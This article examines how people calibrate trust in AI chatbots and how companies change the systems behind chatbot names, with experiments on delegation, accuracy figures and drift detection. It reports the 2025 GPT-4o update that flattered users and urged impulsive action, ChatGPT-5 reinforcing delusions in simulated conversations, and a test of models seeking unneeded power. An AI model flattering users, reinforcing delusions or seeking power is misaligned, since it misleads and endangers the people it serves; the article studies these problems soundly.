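People seem to assume that what is hard for a person is hard for an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) gave ChatGPT 414 school mathematics problems in *Human Learning about AI*. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, and its mistakes were unrelated to how hard people found the problems. Participants still expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard, though the effect was about half as strong as when they predicted another person's answers.

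This assumption can lead people to use an AI for everything or for nothing. In another of their experiments, 117 participants chose 60 times between a person and an AI, and learned after each choice whether their pick had succeeded. People were better at the easy problems (78% against 66%) and the AI was better at the hard ones (66% against 23%), so the best plan was to split the work. But 34% of participants ended up giving the AI all the work when it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a plain "black box".

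The mistake reduced success only slightly. Over ten problems of each type, someone who gave them all to the AI could expect about 13 successes instead of 14. But 60 rounds of feedback had not corrected the mistake, perhaps because participants saw only the result of the option they picked.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 participants use the same simulated assistant to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures. The assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures. Participants did ten questions of each kind, in varying order, and saw the correct answer after each one.

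Participants who finished one task expecting 80% accuracy started the next with expectations about 12 to 17 points higher than those who had finished expecting 40%. Some of this difference may be because some people are more optimistic about AI throughout. Biswas and colleagues count carrying expectations over as an error because the tasks were unrelated. That is a little strict, since models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. But judging this assistant's grammar by its answers about pictures would have been badly misleading.

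Within each task, people changed their expectations in the right direction but only about half as much as the evidence justified. If the results justified a drop from 80% to 70%, people typically lowered their estimate to about 75%.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) also found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. Biswas and colleagues cite research in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use even unrelated algorithms.

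### An announced figure and twenty predictions

The best-known experiments on how a model's stated accuracy affects people's trust in it are older than ChatGPT. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested simple predictors that could only answer yes or no. In the first experiment, 1,994 people guessed whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. They then saw the predictor's answer and could change their own.

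Some participants read that the predictor had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and others got no figure. Everyone saw the same predictions. After 20 of the 40 cases, they saw how many they and the predictor had got right, and the predictor's score was always 80%.

Before people saw the predictor's actual score, those who had read an announced score of 90% or 95% were more likely to switch to its answer than those who had read 60%, 70% or no score. The announced score explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched at that stage, but only 1.4% after they had seen the actual score.

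Even people who had read that the predictor was 95% accurate agreed with it more often after learning that it had scored 80%. Yin and colleagues think people were comparing it with themselves. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done at least as well as the predictor, so 80% looked good to nearly everyone.

In a second experiment, with 757 people, the predictor scored either 55% or 100% on the first 20 cases. After a perfect score, people who had read that its accuracy was 90% still followed it more than those who had read 60%. After a score of 55%, there was no detectable difference. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, used announced figures of 50% and 90%. With this wider gap, the announced figure still had an effect after a score of 55%. People's own observations therefore greatly reduced the effect of the announced figure but did not eliminate it.

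That is sensible when the announced figure comes from different material, but a predictor that is right 80% of the time will still score 14 or lower out of 20 about one time in five.

People may also respond to a figure without thinking much about what it means. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), participants tried to detect deception with a computer's help. They trusted the computer more when told it was 50% accurate than when told nothing about its accuracy. When the researchers also explained the 50% as a frequency, the effect almost disappeared.

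Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, repeated the speed-dating task but also showed people how confident the predictor was in each answer. The predictor's overall accuracy figures affected whether people followed its answers. The confidence scores changed how likely people thought an answer was to be right, but had no reliable effect on whether they followed it. People relied on the predictor's general record even when they had information about the specific answer, although confidence scores can themselves be inaccurate.

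Someone who sees "90% accurate" beside a chatbot's name has to guess which questions the figure covers, unlike someone using a speed-dating predictor, which does only one job.

### Figures and warnings for chatbots

Experiments with chatbots have mostly tested other kinds of information, such as warnings, explanations and sources. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) lists 18 studies of how people deal with AI errors, none of which showed people a leaderboard rank. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of the studies, medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as often with the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" as without it.

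Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising. In another of the studies, descriptions of these failures helped people find errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. The descriptions resemble separate accuracy figures for each kind of question.

People can lose trust in a chatbot without getting better at judging when to rely on it. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people read about the risks of using chatbots for health information. Their trust fell, especially when the risks were about health, but they became no more confident in deciding when to rely on a chatbot. People who knew less about AI tended to lose more trust. A warning like this could put people off right answers as well as wrong ones, so researchers need to measure its effect on each separately.

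*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI alone got 60% of them right.

| What people saw | Their final accuracy |
|---|---|
| The AI's answer | 48.5% |
| The answer and its predicted probability | 47.0% |
| The answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% |
| The answer and a language model's explanation | 72.5% |

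The probability did not help. The last group had the best results on both measures. They agreed with 89.2% of the AI's correct answers, but found the right answer to only 47.5% of the questions it got wrong.

The study seems to have had fewer than 100 participants, and its result may not carry over to other questions. An LSAT question contains nearly everything needed to check an argument about it, but an explanation of a medicine dose can sound just as logical and rest on a false number that the reader has no way to spot. Blanchard and colleagues report research in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers as well as right ones.

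### Believing wrong answers and abandoning good systems

Researchers call it over-reliance when people accept wrong answers from an AI, and under-reliance when they reject right ones. The same people can do both. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered medical questions with and without a language model. Doctors who had been wrong failed to adopt the model's right answer 36% of the time, and doctors who had been right accepted its wrong answer 35% of the time. Their overall accuracy still rose from 71% to 83% with the model. Lay users would probably find it harder to resist the wrong answers.

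In a small part of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), ChatGPT's first response was wrong in 13 cases, and lay users ended up agreeing with it in nine of them.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had already described the opposite finding in 2015. They called it "algorithm aversion", in which people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that this happened even when people had watched the algorithm beat a human forecaster.

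Dreyfuss and Raux found something similar with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parenting questions. Most of its answers were very useful, but it sometimes misunderstood the question. The researchers showed about 900 current or expecting parents some of these failures. Half saw mistakes that a person might make, such as advice on where to install a car seat when someone asked which brand to buy. The other half saw stranger ones, such as advice on brands of baby food. Other parents had rated both kinds of answer equally useless.

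The strange mistakes reduced trust by 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen them chose a link to the chatbot, Dewey, over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Only about 6 people in the first group and 15 in the second went on to use Dewey.

People don't always react so strongly to errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it succeeded.

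| Failures in ten attempts | Average bid | Success rate × $0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

The last column is what a bid would be worth if the tool kept succeeding at the same rate. Going from one failure to five should have lowered bids by 20 cents but lowered them by only 6. People undervalued the best tool most. They may have been cautious because they had seen only ten attempts and had to write the instructions themselves.

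Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complex ones, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Dewey experiment, because the diagram failures followed a pattern people could learn, whereas an answer about baby food doesn't help a parent predict the next mistake.

Whether people trust an AI too much or too little depends largely on whether they can see its errors. The experiments on algorithm aversion and those by Biswas and Anthis showed people the mistakes, but chatbot users often don't get that feedback. When Jones and colleagues withheld the correct answers, students were about as likely to follow a chatbot that had always been wrong as one that had always been right.

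The kind of error also affects trust. A reply about baby food is obviously useless to someone who asked about car seats, so it does little direct harm but may drive the user away from a good chatbot. A wrong but plausible dose doesn't damage the chatbot's reputation until someone checks it. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) summarises research suggesting that people notice a chatbot's contradictions more than its errors. A chatbot that makes the same mistake every time may therefore keep their trust.

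People's confidence in their own ability also affects how much they rely on a chatbot. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants who felt more able to do a task were less likely to leave it to the assistant, even when they judged the assistant equally accurate. An experienced baker may give up on a chatbot after one bad recipe, then accept its advice on a tax return because they feel less able to work that out alone.

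## Is the chatbot you use today the one that earned the record?

People usually attach their trust to a name, such as ChatGPT or Claude, whether that trust comes from a score or from experience. The company that owns the name can change what runs under it at any time, and the record may then describe a system that no longer exists. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, call a change silent if it noticeably affects users and the company makes it without both disclosing it and tying it to a named version and date. An announced change can also make an old record out of date.

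### Seven things a company can change

A chatbot's answer depends on the language model and on everything the company has built around it.

| Layer | What it is | What a change can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers that training adjusts | Improve answers on some subjects and worsen them on others |
| Numerical precision | How exactly the computer stores those numbers | Make the model cheaper to run, sometimes with more mistakes |
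| System prompt | Hidden instructions that come before the user's question | Make answers shorter, friendlier or more cautious |
| Safety filters | Separate programs that check questions and answers | Block an answer or, as with Claude Fable 5, pass the question to another model |
| Search and other tools | Ways for the model to look things up or read files | Supply better or worse sources |
| Reasoning budget | A limit on the model's work before it answers | Make answers faster but less reliable on hard questions |
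| Router | Software that picks a model for each request | Send a question to a stronger or weaker model |

Even at the same moment, systems with the same name can differ in these layers. Abraham and Bucknall found that the hosting company Together AI runs OpenAI's free model gpt-oss-120b in a compact 4-bit format, while another host, Groq, doesn't disclose its format. Microsoft's Azure service adds a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own service for developers doesn't have that filter.

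### Aliases and snapshots

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, such as OpenAI's gpt-5-2025-08-07. An alias, such as gpt-5, is a stable name that the company can point at different snapshots over time.

The Chinese company DeepSeek offered its model under the alias "deepseek-chat" to developers who built it into their own products. DeepSeek's *Change Log* records ten releases under that name, from V2-0517 in May 2024 to V3.2 in December 2025. Developers and the people who used their products got each new model without the developers changing anything.

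The releases came about 63 days apart on average, and two were only a week apart. Someone who asked one question a day and checked every answer would have collected about 63 answers per version. If none was wrong, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 5% by the rule of three. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 300 answers without an error, or ten months at that pace, but the longest gap between releases was five months.

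DeepSeek announced all ten releases, but to learn of them, a user of a third-party product would have had to know that it ran on deepseek-chat and then find a page written for developers.

The system behind a chatbot's name can change even when the name includes a version number. In September 2026 DeepSeek retired its V4 Flash model and temporarily sent requests for "deepseek-v4-flash" to the newer V4.1 Flash. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant that changed the style and quality of its answers without changing the model's name.

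A company's app can also run a different model from the one the company offers developers. When DeepSeek upgraded V4 Flash for developers on July 31, 2026, it left the models in its app and on its website unchanged. Tests of the upgraded model that day therefore did not measure the one app users had.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered people

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users found that it flattered them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, the company had recognized a problem. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

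In less than a week, people using "GPT-4o" got the old version, the new version, the new version with different instructions, and the old version again.

OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the flattery. For one, it had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Most of its tests before the launch looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead. It had no launch test for flattery, so people would not have learned of the problem from the new version's good scores.

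OpenAI expected the update's effect to be subtle, so it didn't announce the change in advance. It later admitted that its release notes had said too little. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's forum, dates the first public explanation to April 29, five days after the rollout began. A fuller account followed on May 2.

OpenAI didn't report how the update affected factual accuracy. An overly agreeable model would probably do the most harm when a user's question contains a mistaken belief, because it is more likely to confirm that belief. Someone who asked only neutral questions might not have noticed a difference.

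### The router behind GPT-5

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, the name covered several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. Its choice depended on the type of conversation, the question's complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Once people reached their usage limit, smaller versions of both models took over.

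Suppose the fast model gets 85% of a user's questions right and the reasoning model gets 95% right. If the router sends 60% of the questions to the reasoning model, regardless of difficulty, the chatbot gets 91% right. If it sends only 10%, the chatbot gets 86% right. A change in the router can make a chatbot less reliable even if neither model changes. OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals such as when users switched models, so the share of questions sent to the reasoning model could have changed from week to week.

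On GPT-5's launch day, the router failed for several hours, and many users thought the model was worse than they had expected. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day that the fault had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025).

Willison noted that older models disappeared without notice from a user's account as soon as GPT-5 arrived, and that old conversations reopened in GPT-5. After complaints, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users. It also let people choose between automatic, fast and thinking modes, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*.

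In December 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant the default for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan, and stopped automatically switching them to the reasoning model. Wired spotted the change in the company's release notes, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*.

One name still covered several models in late 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for October, "GPT-6" in ordinary chats meant GPT-6 Sol for most paying users and GPT-6 Luna for free and Go users, while the Pro reasoning option used GPT-6 Astra. A free user who looked up Astra's benchmark scores would have been reading about a model their chats didn't use.

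### Anthropic's faults in 2025

In August and early September 2025, people complained that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent. Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three separate bugs in the systems that run its models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's findings:

- One bug misrouted requests. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
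- A wrong setting on some servers corrupted the output of three models for between four and nine days.
- A fault in a compiler, which translates programs into instructions for a chip, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and each bug produced different symptoms on different machines. Two people could therefore ask the same model the same question and get answers of different quality. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) reports that the server fault also inserted stray characters into some replies. A user could spot those characters, but not an answer that was only slightly worse.

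If a model normally answers 90% of requests correctly, and a fault cuts this to 60% for 16% of requests, its overall accuracy falls to about 85%. Few users would notice a drop of that size from their own questions.

According to Anthropic's public incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), the first bug began on August 5. The company opened an investigation in early September, told users about two of the bugs on September 9 and published a technical account on September 17. It said it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

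The bugs also affected developers who connected to Claude directly. Requesting a particular snapshot would probably not have protected them, because a snapshot only keeps the model's weights the same, and the bugs were in the infrastructure used to run the model.

### Two cases from 2026

In January 2026, people using GPT-5.2 Thinking in ChatGPT could choose how long the model reasoned before answering. On January 10, OpenAI shortened the Standard and Light settings because it had seen that users preferred faster replies. By mistake, it also shortened Extended, the setting for people who wanted more thorough reasoning. OpenAI restored Extended on February 4 and described the error in that day's release notes. For those 25 days, users who chose Extended got less reasoning than the same setting had provided before.

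Anthropic had a more complicated problem that spring with Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three changes:

1. On March 4, it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, so that people would not have to wait so long.
2. On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning from some sessions, so Claude seemed forgetful and repeated itself.
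3. On April 16, it added a line to the system prompt asking for shorter replies. One of its tests later showed a 3% drop in performance because of that line.

Anthropic explained the first change in a message in the product when it made the change. It did not explain the bug until April 23, four weeks after the bug began and nearly two weeks after fixing it.

None of this affected the model developers reached through Anthropic's API. A tester who reran a benchmark that way in early April would have found nothing wrong, even though people using Claude Code were getting worse results. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problem at first either.

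OpenAI explained the flattery and the broken router within days, perhaps because so many people had noticed them. Users waited longer for explanations of the subtler faults, from one week for the Claude Code prompt to five weeks for the first of Anthropic's 2025 bugs. All these cases come from the companies' own accounts, so we can't tell from them how many changes went unexplained.

### What outsiders can find out

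Abraham and Bucknall measured how much companies disclose about such changes. Their Silent Updates Scorecard covers nine developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and has 29 questions, such as whether software developers using a model can stay on an exact version and whether the company publishes a list of changes. They also scored seven companies that host other developers' models.

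One author scored all nine developers, using public documents and ordinary developer access, and recorded a source for each score. For older practices, this author used archived web pages from up to a year earlier. The other author checked whether the evidence justified the scores but didn't score the developers independently. The average score was 16.4 out of 37, and scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

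Seven of the nine run a consumer chatbot that Abraham and Bucknall could compare with the version for developers. None of the seven disclosed which dated snapshot its chatbot used. A label such as "GPT-5" didn't count as disclosure, because it can refer to many versions. When Chishti and colleagues tested Claude through its website, they could record only the time and the model name shown on the screen.

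None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the system they were using was the one the company had tested. OpenAI's GPT-5 report, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't link them to a dated snapshot. Anthropic came closest by naming a fixed version and stating that it had tested the final release. Users still had to trust that the company was serving them the same weights, instructions and filters.

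These results measure what companies disclose, not whether they are honest. Seven of the nine companies published numerical safety results, and a company that offers no proof may still be running exactly what it tested. There was only one rater, so some of the close calls could have gone the other way. Abraham and Bucknall also give two different counts, three and four, of the companies that document changes in behaviour for each version. The two zeros are more convincing because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples.

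Independent testers could fill part of the gap by rerunning benchmarks, but six of the nine companies have terms that restrict or may discourage this. Cohere explicitly bans benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products, which they could apply to benchmarking. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and the press reported that benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns.

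The broader clauses haven't prevented independent testing. Vals AI and Artificial Analysis regularly publish results for several of these companies, sometimes with their cooperation. The clauses matter more to testers whom a company sees as rivals or whose findings it dislikes. Abraham and Bucknall propose legally protecting people who run benchmarks in good faith and requiring companies to log changes to system prompts, filters and routers.

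### Reasons to want updates

A chatbot that never changed would keep making the same mistakes and have no information about recent events unless it could search for them. When GPT-4o became too flattering, OpenAI fixed it by changing the model again under the same name.

Updates often make answers better. Five of the ten deepseek-chat entries give scores from before and after the change, and every score rose. In March 2025, for example, the model's accuracy on the science test GPQA rose from 59.1% to 68.4%. When GPT-5.5 Instant replaced GPT-5.3 Instant as ChatGPT's default in 2026, OpenAI reported 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on prompts about subjects such as medicine, law and finance, according to Tech Edition's *OpenAI brings ChatGPT deeper into work tools, voice and browser workflows*. The companies chose and ran these tests themselves, but so many gains over two years are unlikely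 to be just advertising.

Developers can often keep using the same version of a model. Five of the nine companies on the scorecard document how to request a fixed snapshot, and when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it changed nothing for developers. But snapshots expire. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon's service listed it until September. People who use a chatbot app can at most pick a model from a menu.

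A stronger guarantee is technically possible. The hosting company Replicate identifies each version of a model by a content hash, a short code that a program calculates from the files. Changing even one character in the files would almost certainly produce a different code. A tester can publish the code with a score, so anyone can later check that they are using the same version. A consumer chatbot would be harder to cover because it may combine several models, a router, filters and live search results. But a company could still publish a code for each model and a dated list of changes to the rest.

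### How an old record can mislead

Suppose a chatbot's accuracy was a before an update and is b now, and a share s of the answers in someone's record came before the update. If every answer was scored correctly, the accuracy in the record will on average be sa + (1 − s)b, which differs from the current accuracy by s(a − b).

| Accuracy before → after the update | What the record shows if 80% of it is old | Error |
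|---|---|---|
| 80% → 95% | 83% | 12 points too low |
| 95% → 80% | 92% | 12 points too high |

An old benchmark score is the case where s is 1, so the error is the whole of the change.

An update can also improve a chatbot overall but make it worse for one person. Chishti and colleagues cite research in which newer models had higher average scores but failed some tasks that older ones had passed. If a tenth of a test's questions are about tax, accuracy could fall from 80% to 70% on those and rise from 80% to 90% on the rest, which would raise the overall score from 80% to 88%. Someone who asked only about tax would have been better off with the old version.

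Earlier answers are still useful evidence after some updates, but a completely new model should be judged from scratch. In March 2026, OpenAI changed GPT-5.3 Instant to use fewer teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe", which probably had little effect on its factual accuracy. But the description of a change doesn't always predict its effects. Anthropic's instruction to keep replies shorter also made Claude Code worse at programming.

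People may hold on to an outdated bad impression of a chatbot longer than an outdated good one. A person who keeps using a chatbot after it gets worse may notice the new errors. Someone who gave up on chatbots in 2024 because of invented references gets no new answers, so they can't learn from their own experience that the systems have improved.

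## When users say a chatbot has got worse, has the chatbot changed?

By July 2023, many enthusiasts were convinced from their own use that GPT-4 was getting worse, as Narayanan and Kapoor noted in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). OpenAI denied degrading the model. Two years later, users made similar complaints about Claude and were right, because three bugs had damaged its answers.

A sincere complaint can also be mistaken. Chatbots often give different answers to the same question, so the user may have had a run of bad ones by chance. Or the user may now expect more, and be disappointed by an answer that would have impressed them a year ago.

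### Two versions of GPT-4

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. They gave both snapshots the same questions on eight tasks, with the randomness setting close to zero. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Saying whether a number is prime | 84.0% correct | 51.1% correct |
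| Counting the "happy numbers" in a range | 83.6% correct | 35.2% correct |
| US medical licensing exam | 86.6% correct | 82.4% correct |
| Questions that need several Wikipedia articles | 1.2% correct | 37.8% correct |
| Short programs | 52% ran as written and passed | 10% ran as written and passed |
| Opinion surveys | 97.6% answered | 22.1% answered |

GPT-3.5, by contrast, improved on both number tasks, from 49.6% to 76.2% on primes and from 30.6% to 48.2% on happy numbers. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.

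Much of the shift in GPT-4's scores came from changes in how it set out its answers. On the number tasks, Chen and colleagues asked it to think step by step. When asked whether a number was prime, the March version wrote an average of 638 characters, while the June version wrote about four, usually just "[No]". Without the step-by-step instruction, GPT-4 got 27% of the happy-number questions right in March and 32% in June.

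The June version had started to add formatting marks around the programs it wrote. After Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code, 52% of the March programs passed, compared with 70% of the June ones. Someone who copied code from a chat window was therefore getting better programs, but software that ran GPT-4's replies automatically would have broken. Format may also explain part of the big improvement on the Wikipedia questions. In one example, the March version found the right answer but wrote it in a form that the surrounding software couldn't read.

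### The prime numbers

The first version of the study attracted attention mainly for a more dramatic result. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March and 2.4% in June. But the test included no other numbers, so a model that always said "prime" would have scored 100%.

Narayanan and Kapoor tested both versions on 500 numbers that were not prime. The March version called almost all of them prime, while the June version called almost none of them prime. In their view, both versions were guessing, and the only change was in which answer they usually guessed.

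Chen and colleagues later added 500 non-primes, which produced the 84.0% and 51.1% in the table. They drew the new numbers at random from the non-primes between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which are even or end in 5. Someone who looked only at the last digit, calling those numbers non-prime and all others prime, would have scored about 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with small factors to prevent such shortcuts. The March score is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 could ever test for primes, although Chen and colleagues read eight of its answers and found the reasoning mostly sound.

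Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities from its behaviour. A model acquires its capabilities in a long and expensive first stage of training, which companies don't repeat for the same model. Companies regularly do later, cheaper training that affects which capabilities the model uses for a given request. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the study had found changed behaviour and no evidence of lost capability.

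They also admit that this is little comfort to a user whose usual way of asking has stopped working. GPT-4 did become much less reliable at counting happy numbers for people who asked it to work step by step.

The medical exam shows how two users could honestly disagree about whether an update made a chatbot worse. GPT-4's score fell by only about 4 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. If every changed answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, about 8% of the answers became wrong and about 4% became right.

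The study doesn't show that OpenAI changed anything secretly. It compared two snapshots that the company had openly dated, through the connection for developers.

### Looking for changes from outside

Finding unannounced changes requires repeatedly checking a model that is supposed to stay the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to do this. A language model writes by calculating a probability for every token that could come next. Some companies let developers see the logarithms of the highest probabilities, usually for 5 to 20 tokens.

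Every hour, the researchers sent each model the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply and recorded the log probabilities. These vary slightly even when nobody has changed the model, because servers process requests in batches and may use different chips. The researchers therefore averaged each token's values over 24 samples and compared them with the average over the next 24:

S = (1/n) × Σ |average before − average after|

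Here n is the number of tokens and Σ adds up the differences. They reported a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1 means that tokens became very roughly 2.7 times more or less likely.

Researchers monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer models to developers, from 10 providers. The study ran for more than four months, but they monitored each endpoint for less than three months on average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints run by seven of the providers, or about one suspected change per endpoint every 14 months.

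All but three of the changes affected open-weight models. Each provider decides how to run these models, so their behaviour can change even though the weights are public. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two wouldn't give details, though one of those, Nebius, said it made changes regularly.

OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes over a combined 6.9 years of observation. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.4 detectable changes per endpoint per year. This is weak evidence about whether ChatGPT has changed, because its system prompt, filters and router can change without affecting those endpoints.

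The method can't show what changed or whether the answers got worse. One of the 37 changes was probably just a difference in how the software turned tokens into text. The high threshold would also have missed smaller changes, and nobody has a list of the actual changes to check the results against.

Most endpoints don't reveal how likely the model was to choose each word. To detect changes in those, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, looked for short prompts to which a model was almost equally likely to reply with either of two words. At the lowest randomness setting, even a tiny change to the model tends to make it reply with the same word every time. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for an older Mistral model to an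 entirely different one.

A user of a chat app can't run either test, because the app shows no probabilities and has no randomness setting. Developers' documentation doesn't always help, since Abraham and Bucknall found that only two of nine companies publish a central list of which snapshot each alias currently points to.

### The same version, asked twice

A difference between March and June means little unless we know how much the answers differ when the model stays the same. Chen and colleagues checked this for GPT-3.5 on the opinion surveys. Between the two snapshots, 27% of the answers changed. When they ran the same snapshot twice, 2.8% of the answers changed for March and 7.0% for June, so most of the 27% must reflect a real change. They give no such figure for the medical exam, so some of the 12.2% could be chance.

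The same problem affects a user's own test. Suppose someone asks a chatbot the same 20 questions in spring and autumn, and it has an 80% chance of getting each one right both times. There is still about a one in six chance that it will get at least three fewer right in autumn. Full Fact could see this sort of variation directly when it asked chatbots the same 22 questions every day.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) recommends comparing each model with itself to check how consistent the measurement is before looking for change. A disposition is a stable tendency, such as refusing dangerous requests. Kaplan had 40 versions and set-ups of two small models answer every question twice. On questions about whether the model would take more power or resources than it needed, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage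 points.

The smallest change such a test will detect 80% of the time is 2.8 times the standard error of the difference. For Kaplan's 180 questions on this subject (30 questions in six wordings each), that was about 3 points for a model that answered very consistently and up to about 11 for one that didn't.

A change can also be noticeable only in some settings. Kaplan trained one model on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and compared it with a version trained only on good advice. The first model gave the desired answer to the questions about power and resources 30 percentage points less often with reasoning off, but only 1.2 points less often with reasoning on, a gap small enough to be chance. These were small models that Kaplan had altered on purpose, but a company's update could in principle also have effects that only people using the chatbot with reasoning off notice.

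Kaplan cites a test of ChatGPT-5 as an example of drift in a real product, because the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour reversed within two months. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play a trusting user in 14 conversations of 20 turns each, about subjects such as conspiracies and secret signs. They compared their results from October 2025 with an August run that used the same openings and the same model name, gpt-5-chat-latest.

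In August, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, as helpful behaviour, such as suggesting professional help. In October, the helpful behaviour clearly outweighed the harmful. An AI model graded both sets of conversations. Human graders, who assessed only the October conversations, found about 2.6 times as much helpful behaviour as harmful.

The name was an alias, which OpenAI said pointed to the GPT-5 snapshot then in use in ChatGPT, so a change of model is a natural explanation. ChatGPT-4o gave roughly the same results in both months, so the test itself is less likely to have changed. But Kirgis and colleagues don't report running the ChatGPT-5 test twice in the same month, and 14 conversations is a small sample. The test measured how the chatbot treats a vulnerable user, so the reversal doesn't show whether its factual answers became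 more accurate.

Tests run through the connection developers use can also misrepresent how the app behaves. In October, ChatGPT-4o showed about 1.7 times as much harmful behaviour through that connection as on ChatGPT's website.

### When people expect more

In 2023, people who doubted that OpenAI had degraded GPT-4 mostly thought that users were noticing more of its limitations as they gained experience with it. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, November 2026) tests a version of this idea using old Arena votes on anonymous answers.

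From data covering May 2023 to August 2024, Chen, Zheng and Zhu kept only the 1,260,967 votes in which both models were fixed, either as dated snapshots or as open-weight models. For the same pair of models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from all causes combined. The average share was 17.1%. The share rose in all 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes in both an early and a late period, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

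Throughout 2024, the stronger model won about two thirds of the votes that picked a winner. Its share could have moved by at most about 2 points, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. If voters had become careless, the stronger model's share should have moved towards 50%. Its share did fall at first in 2023, but there were few votes then.

Both results can be true under a simple model in which voters reject both answers if even the better one falls below their standard. Raising that standard produces more rejections but doesn't change which answer is better.

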